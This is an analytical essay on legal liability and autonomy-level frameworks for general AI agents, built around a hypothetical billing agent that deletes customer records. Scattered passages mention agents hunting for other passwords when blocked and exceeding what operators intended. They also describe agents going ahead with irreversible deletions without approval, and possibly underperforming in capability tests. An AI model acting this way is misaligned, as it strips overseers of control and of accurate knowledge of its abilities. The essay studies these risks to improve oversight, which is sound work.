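The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

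A victim must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release.

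Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act both contribute to the damage. A court may reduce it only if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was at fault.

A repairer might use an AI agent to tidy up a client's home computer. The agent proposes a command that will erase the family photographs, and the repairer approves it without looking. If the agent was defective, its maker owes the client full compensation, although the maker may be able to recover part of it from the repairer. If the client had approved the command instead, a court could reduce the award. The agent's autonomy level is the same in both cases because a human approves the command, but the compensation may differ depending on whether that human is also the victim.

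Proof is often the harder problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) observes that damage from an unsupervised system is difficult to connect to anything a person did, so proof has to focus on the system's behaviour. To help victims, the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and requires them to presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The lack of supervision therefore changes what the victim has to prove, and how, more than who the defendant is.

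### The deleted customer records

The engineer could be either an approver or an observer when the billing agent deletes the 8,000 records. An approver sees a request to remove duplicate accounts and clicks "yes". An observer has switched approvals off and gone home, and finds the damage in the morning. In both cases, the latest backup is a week old. Some customers receive wrong bills, others lose their service for days, and the company spends a month rebuilding accounts.

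Under the principle that liability follows control, the company would pay more in the approver case and the developer more in the observer case. Courts would probably not see it that way:

| | Engineer as approver | Engineer as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible carelessness by the company | The engineer didn't read the request; the company allowed too little time to check it | The company let an unattended agent delete records without a recent backup |
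| Possible fault of the developer | The prompt hid how many records would go | The product offered unattended deletion with no safeguard |
| What the developer will argue | The company's own engineer agreed to it | The company chose to remove the approval step |

In both columns, the company is the obvious party for the customers to sue. If the engineer was careless, the company is liable as the employer, and if the engineer was asleep, it is liable for its own decision to leave the agent unsupervised with access to the database. The "user" in a scale of autonomy is the engineer, who is unlikely to be the one to pay damages, and the levels don't account for the employer.

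(Vicarious liability for the agent itself would lead to the same result more directly. Courts have applied the doctrine to people, and an AI agent isn't a legal person, but some scholars would extend it to the companies that deploy autonomous machines.)

How much the customers recover depends on what they lost. Many American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, a difficulty that Interface also lists for AI agents. The customers may do better under data protection law or their contracts with the company.

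The new European directive would do little here. It compensates only natural persons, so the billing company can't use it to claim against the developer. It covers the destruction of data such as the family's lost photographs, but not data used for professional purposes, such as the company's billing records. It also doesn't cover a customer who lost only money because of a wrong bill.

In a dispute between the company and the developer, the contract is likely to matter most. Software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay if their product fails, and a business customer may have accepted such a limit long before anyone chose an approval setting. If the dispute reaches a court that divides fault, the two roles give each side different arguments. The approval is a much stronger argument for the developer if the prompt read "permanently delete 8,000 customer accounts" than if it read "run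 cleanup script".

The company may be no better off in the observer case, because it chose to switch off approvals, and a court could consider that more careless than approving an action in a hurry. The developer's position would be worse if it had shipped the agent with approvals off by default or advertised it as safe to leave unsupervised with live data. An autonomy level doesn't record these facts, but a log of who changed which setting would.

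### Where capability comes in

Liability in negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that depends on what the agent can do. Nobody needs to foresee the restart script deleting customer records, because it can't reach them. The billing agent can write and run its own code, so its owner should expect that it could delete anything its password allows. If tests have also shown that the agent looks for other passwords when blocked, even removing its access to the database may not be enough. California makes a similar argument in a suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 and not yet decided, in which it calls the July break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

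A developer's capability tests can become evidence against it. If the results show a danger, the developer can't plausibly claim to be surprised by it. This could tempt companies to test less, but a court may hold that a careful developer would have run the tests.

Capability also affects how much care is reasonable. A well-known American formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

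B < P × L

In most cases a precaution removes only part of the risk, so its cost should be set against the loss it would prevent. Suppose a wrongful deletion would cost $2 million, and the billing agent has a 1 in 500 chance of causing one on any night. The expected loss is $4,000 a night. A better agent with a 1 in 20,000 chance would bring it down to $100. The company could have an engineer approve every deletion, or make a nightly backup that would reduce the cost of a deletion to $50,000. If the engineer catches 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the figures are:

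| Precaution | Cost per night | Expected saving, weaker agent | Expected saving, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves deletions | $100 | $544 | $14 |
| Nightly backup | $20 | $3,900 | $98 |

Either precaution alone is worth its cost with the weaker agent, but only the backup is worth it with the better one. Once the backup exists, the engineer is no longer worth paying for even with the weaker agent, because the expected loss is only $100 a night and approvals would cost $100 to save about $14.

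All these numbers except the 13.6% are invented. Courts rarely calculate so precisely, and many never use the formula. But the example shows how the factors people try to grade affect a judgement of negligence. The agent's capability mostly changes P. Its access to the database, and whether anyone can undo its actions, change L. The engineer's approval is one of the precautions.

If its customers sued, a company that had an approver but no backup would therefore be in a much weaker position than one that had a backup but no approver. The customers' lawyer would want the agent's error rate, a list of what its password gave it access to, the date of the last backup, and a record of how long the approver took to click "yes". The agent's autonomy level would help somewhat in deciding which of these to ask for first.

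## Where role-based levels fail for general agents

Engineers devised role-based levels for machines that did one kind of work. A J3016 level applies to a car's driving feature, and Sheridan and Verplank had undersea mechanical arms in mind. The billing agent is a general agent, so the company might later ask it to answer customers' emails or choose a new card-payment supplier. Its work and the risks could then change completely while its password and approval settings stayed the same.

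### A domain with no edge

A level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. The level indicates what to expect only in those conditions. A general agent has no such specification, so a company can't tell from a level 4 label whether an engineer's occasional approval is enough for repairing code, choosing a supplier, or both.

Even a level 5 car, whose domain is unlimited, only drives, so SAE International could list what driving involves and assign each duty to the driver or the system. Nobody can write such a list for a general agent, which can do almost any computer-based work, so the agent lacks a fixed set of duties as well as a fixed domain. During a code repair, for example, somebody has to watch the rate of wrong charges, but when the agent chooses a supplier, somebody should check whether it has relied on the suppliers'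 own advertising.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises the same problem for general AI models and argues that, without defined operating conditions, they have too many possible applications for a safety assessment to be tractable. Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors define the conditions in which a system should behave properly, identify the hazards within them, and examine what could take the system outside them. For the billing agent, these conditions might include the payment code and its logs, a test copy of the customer data, and changes that reach at most 1% of customers on the first day. The role of "approver" would then be fairly definite, because the engineer would know what kinds of request to expect.

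Assigning an autonomy level for a specific domain works well for a company that deploys an agent, but less well for the developer that sells it. A law firm and a hospital may use the same product, so it has no single domain or level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* can include domain boundaries in its levels because it covers only one profession.

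Something also has to keep the agent inside its domain, as barriers do for an airport shuttle. An agent told to "work only on billing" has to judge for itself whether a fault in the customer database counts as billing, and the general agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence. Passwords and network rules restrict an agent more reliably than instructions do.

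Recording the domain separately from the role also helps. Zheng and colleagues widen the scope as permissions increase, from a workflow at A3 to a whole system at A4 and an organisation at A5. A company that wants an agent to run one small workflow without step-by-step supervision has no level that fits.

### A thousand actions, three grades

People also change roles as they work with an agent. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) considers it normal to switch between closely supervised and largely unsupervised work several times in one task.

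Suppose the billing agent takes 1,000 actions while repairing the double charges. Nobody reviews 990 of them, and the engineer approves nine. The remaining one permanently deletes a set of old payment records that the agent has mistaken for clutter. The agent announces the deletion, waits half an hour, and goes ahead when nobody objects. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels cover single steps, so each action gets its own level:

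| Action | Number | What the agent did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs, editing and testing code | 970 | Acted, then listed the actions in its report | 7 |
| Making temporary copies of test files | 20 | Acted, and recorded the actions only in its log | 8 |
| Deploying code to a group of customers | 9 | Waited for the engineer's approval | 5 |
| Deleting the old payment records | 1 | Gave notice and went ahead when nobody objected | 6 |

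Grading the session by its typical action puts it at level 7. Grading it by its highest-level action puts it at level 8, because of twenty file copies that were unlikely to harm anyone. Grading it by its riskiest action puts it at level 6, the lowest of the three, even though the deletion is what should worry the company most. Averaging doesn't help, because the average is 7.001 and would have barely changed, to 7.000, if the engineer had approved the deletion.

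On the five-role scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the developer could reasonably call the engineer an approver, because the agent asked before every deployment. The engineer approved only 0.9% of all the actions, but 90% of the ten that could have seriously harmed customers. The one dangerous action taken without approval was the one that nobody could undo, and neither percentage reflects this.

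A defender of levels can reply that they should grade single steps or features, as the older scales did, and not a whole session. Safin and Balta use the five roles this way. In their account, adding a checkpoint at a step moves the agent towards level 4 for that step, and removing one moves it towards level 5.

The reply is correct, but it gives up the single grade that made levels attractive to regulators and buyers. Grading an agent by its riskiest action would restore a single grade, but someone would have to identify that action beforehand. This is feasible for a parking feature, whereas a general agent may encounter a riskier action in a later job.

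### When the user is another AI

Feng and colleagues let an AI agent fill the user's role. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

The billing company could set up a similar chain. At two in the morning, a monitoring program detects a rise in duplicate charges and starts a manager agent. The manager agent plans the repair and gives the billing agent one command at a time. The billing agent passes the log search to a third agent, which runs only when called. Although no person knows that a repair is under way, the billing and search agents are both at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, because each has a user, in this case another agent, that directs everything it does.

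Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign tasks. But one agent that can start work by itself is enough to set the others going. Osmani describes such systems as the frontier of software engineering. In them, a manager agent responds to a trigger, gives work to other agents, checks the results, and brings people only the decisions that need them. Someone who examined each agent separately could find low levels nearly everywhere.

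Automated approvers cause a similar problem. The reviewer agent that can handle approvals in OpenAI's Codex isn't the user under Feng and colleagues' definition, because it didn't make the initial request. If it handles every approval, the user isn't involved and the coding agent is probably at level 5. But if a manager agent makes the request and approves the actions, the manager is the user and the coding agent is at level 4. The approver could be the same AI model reading the same prompts in both cases.

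An automated approver may be at least as safe as a human one. In Anthropic's approval study, software stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But a regulator who reads "approver" will assume that a person knew about the action and could have refused it.

This difficulty is the easiest to fix. An assessor can trace the requests and approvals up to a person, then grade the whole system by that person's role. The two-in-the-morning repair is then at or near level 5, however closely the billing agent follows instructions. Safin and Balta similarly say that a system's effective autonomy rises when another agent replaces a human who handles part of a job. The record needs only one more entry for each role, to show whether a person or an AI fills it.

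Assigning a role-based level gets harder when the agents belong to different companies. The billing agent might ask the bank's agent whether a payment went through. A bank employee might supervise the bank's agent closely, but that employee isn't overseeing the repair. An autonomy certificate exchanged by the two agents would have to include which human, at which company, can stop what.

### Roles that the agent doesn't keep to

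A role-based level for an agent depends on the agent's behavior as well as the person's. In a car, it is usually the person who fails to keep to the role, and may fall asleep or look at a phone. An engineer working with an agent is an approver only if the agent waits for approval, and a consultant only if it asks for advice. Two reports describe agents that went beyond what the people running them had intended: METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. A level assigned beforehand would have described the roles those people thought they had, not how the agents behaved.

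A deployment tool that rejects any request without an engineer's sign-off keeps the engineer's role in place whatever the agent tries. This may be enough for a narrow agent, but a general agent that writes and runs code may have many other ways to reach the same result, and the sign-off requirement doesn't cover them. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide to how much authority security teams should give their AI agents, recommends classifying code by its effects, so a script that deletes records needs permission to delete. If nobody can predict the effects, the guide recommends that a person inspect the code and approve each run.

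That rule could bring back the forty approvals for a coding agent, because the agent runs new code all day. Running the code in a sandbox with no access to live systems or customer data avoids this. The agent can then run any code during the repair, and the engineer has to inspect only what leaves the sandbox.

Zeltser also admits that few of the products that agents connect to can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another proceed. If neither software nor a manual check can enforce a permission, Zeltser advises lowering it to a level that the team can enforce. A company that followed this advice would probably have to lower quite a few of its written levels.

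### A level for each clinical action

Some recent proposals grade actions instead of agents. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical AI:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies information |
| A1: advisory decision support | Advises on a decision |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise |
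| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without a person authorising each case |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes |

A level applies to one action, for one task, in a particular hospital workflow. The same system could be at A2 when it prepares a prescription and at A3 when it reminds a patient about an appointment. The most important boundary is between A2, which requires a person to give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation at the time, and A3, which does not.

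This sorts the billing agent's 1,000 actions more clearly than the ten levels did. The nine deployments are at A2. The deletion belongs with the 990 unreviewed actions, at A3 or above, because an engineer who doesn't reply hasn't explicitly authorised anything. An engineer who clicks "yes" to the thirty-eighth prompt without understanding it hasn't given the informed authorisation that A2 requires, although an assessor would struggle to detect this from the settings.

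A role-based level doesn't show how much harm an action could do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares two tools at the same level of autonomy, one that summarises administrative matters for staff and one that explains a trial to people deciding whether to take part. A mistake by the second could lead someone to consent to a risk they don't understand.

Liu and Liu deal with harm in a companion article, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), on AI that takes physical action, such as moving a patient in bed. They argue that authority requires competence but should also depend on whether people can recover from a failure. They ask whether someone would detect the failure, whether anyone could interrupt it, whether it is reversible or can at least be compensated for clinically, and whether its consequences have limits. If an action fails these tests,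 the hospital has to restrict it, redesign it or refuse to authorise it.

The same questions apply to software, and the answers for deleting the payment records are all bad. Nobody may notice until a customer disputes an old charge, nobody can stop the deletion once it has run, the records are gone, and the loss could affect every customer. A simple redesign would have the agent move the records to an archive for 90 days instead, which the company could let it do without asking for approval.

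Buyers lose the convenience of one label because a system that prepares prescriptions, orders tests and writes to patients has a separate level for each task, and a hospital with a different workflow may have to assign the levels again. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* accepts a similar inconvenience when it recommends reporting four dimensions of autonomy, from what a robot can do to who remains accountable, because a single label would hide differences among them. Liu and Liu also leave open whether different assessors would choose the same levels and how much work the scheme would create. They apply it to existing systems and invented scenarios, which shows how to use it but not whether it makes care safer.

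### A row for each workflow

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row sets separate autonomy levels for up to five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The levels are manual, advisory, supervised (a person approves each action), conditional (the AI acts alone within set limits) and independent (a person audits afterwards). Each row also lists who is accountable for the AI's actions, where people can intervene, what risk remains and when the permissions expire.

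The billing company might fill in its row like this:

| Kind of action | In the billing repair | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening logs and payment code | Independent |
| Write | Editing code in a sandbox | Conditional |
| Send | Emailing customers about refunds | Supervised |
| Spend | Issuing refunds | Advisory |
| Delete | Removing old payment records | Supervised |

For a general agent, the row works like an operational design domain, because its permissions apply only to that workflow. If the agent also chooses suppliers, that work needs its own row. Zeltser recommends giving the agent a separate identity, with its own passwords, for each workflow. Otherwise it could use the permissions from the most permissive row in all its work. The company would also need a default for work that has no row, and "supervised" seems a sensible choice.

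The matrix works well for the small language model that restarts the billing server. Stopping a program counts as deleting, because the contents of its memory are lost. Zeltser allows a high level of autonomy for deleting in a workflow that restarts stuck services, because the memory held nothing worth keeping. He allows only a low level in a workflow that stops suspicious programs, where the memory may be the only evidence of an attack. The server agent can therefore work through the night without the company classing it as highly dangerous.

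Zeltser also covers agents that pass work to each other. An agent that may draft emails but not send them doesn't gain the right to send by handing its draft to an agent that can. If the company enforces this rule, it stops a chain of agents from adding to its authority, but it doesn't put a person in the chain.

The expiry date is probably the most useful addition. A role-based level normally lasts until someone decides to change it, so an engineer's emergency exception can become permanent because nobody revisits it. In the matrix, permissions above "supervised" drop to "supervised" on the expiry date, and the named person has to look at the agent's record before renewing them. A major change to the model also reopens the decision.

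Zeltser intends the extra approvals after an expiry to push people to renew promptly. But while a row is expired, the engineer has to approve even requests to read a log, and the approval study suggests that people do worse as prompts accumulate. A missed deadline could therefore weaken the check on deployments. The company could avoid this by suspending the agent's work when a row expires, or by exempting harmless reads from the drop.

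The work of maintaining the matrix also grows quickly. A company with 12 workflows could have 60 levels to set, and if every row lasted six months, its managers would have 24 renewals a year. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows, which is more realistic. A general agent makes the matrix harder to maintain because its users can create a new workflow by typing a sentence.

It is also not always obvious which kind an action belongs to. Zeltser counts a change as a write only if the AI can fully undo it in the same system, using authority it already has and without relying on a saved copy. One assessor might call a deployment a write because the agent can put the old code back, while another might call it a deletion because the old code survives only in an archive. Under the row above, the deployment would require approval if classed as a deletion, but perhaps not if classed as a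 write.

The two schemes agree on where the largest change occurs. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the step from supervised to conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the AI can then act without a person approving each action. This step matches Liu and Liu's boundary between A2 and A3. The dental framework also puts its critical transition where the AI moves from advice to delegated action. Zeltser adapted his levels from those used for cars, so the schemes are not wholly independent of earlier thinking. Still, a company that found all these levels too much work could keep only this boundary and list the actions that need a person's approval each time.

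### One agent or ten

A level also describes only one agent, while a person may be supervising several. To address this, Osmani separates agency, here meaning how far one agent may go before it checks in with a person, from orchestration, meaning how many agents are working and how they are coordinated.

The second measure matters because supervision takes time. If the billing agent needs 40 approvals for one repair, and the engineer spends 30 seconds on each, the repair takes 20 minutes of the engineer's attention. Ten such agents would need 400 approvals, or three hours and 20 minutes. The engineer could no longer supervise them well alongside any other work, yet each agent's role-based level would be the same as before. Zeltser's row would not show the change either, unless someone thought to record the number of agents as a risk.

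This addition is easy to make, since a company can count its agents. But Osmani then recombines both measures into a single ladder of six levels, in which working with many agents begins at level 4, on the grounds that people tend to gain experience of both together. The two measures are more useful when kept separate, because the ladder has no place for a team with ten closely supervised agents, which is near the bottom for agency and near the top for orchestration.

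Osmani also argues that the level should depend on how well people can check the work, rather than on the task's name. Restructuring a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to undo the changes may justify more autonomy than writing documentation with no reliable source to check it against. In a matrix, a row labeled "billing repair" could cover one fault that the tests would catch and another that they would miss, and the agent would have the same freedom for both. This is a practitioner's advice, and Osmani gives no measurements of whether teams that follow it have fewer failures.

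### Whether capability-based levels do better

Capability-based levels also need a domain. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* finds that the most complex work an agent can reliably complete varies with the type of work, the skills involved, the model and the software around it. The billing agent could therefore get a high grade for code and a low one for choosing suppliers. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) recommends that researchers who call an agent general say where it is general, by giving its position in a standard list of domains and tasks, such as booking tickets within travel on the web. They could then make a specific claim, such as success on at least 80% of airline websites.

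Mixed sessions cause less trouble for capability-based levels, because the agent's capability is the same for all 1,000 actions, regardless of the engineer's nine approvals. Someone still has to combine the agent's results on different tasks into one grade, but the grade's purpose usually determines how. A company worried about misuse should look at the agent's most dangerous ability, while one deciding whether to let it do a job unsupervised should look at its weakest ability among those the job requires.

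A capability grade also doesn't depend on whether the user is a person or an AI, but it depends heavily on whether testers examine one agent or the group. ExxonMobil's three specialised agents were each less capable than the system they formed. Safin and Balta argue more generally that evaluating models individually can't capture behaviour that emerges when agents interact. The billing company would have to test the manager agent, the billing agent and the automated approver together, and again whenever it replaced one of them.

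The main advantage of capability-based levels here is that they don't assume the agent will keep to its role. But the grade is accurate only if the agent does its best in the test, and an agent that ignores limits at work might also hold back when tested. The grade also doesn't measure how likely an agent is to overstep its role. Two agents that could both get past an approval step receive the same grade, even if one stops and asks while the other goes ahead.
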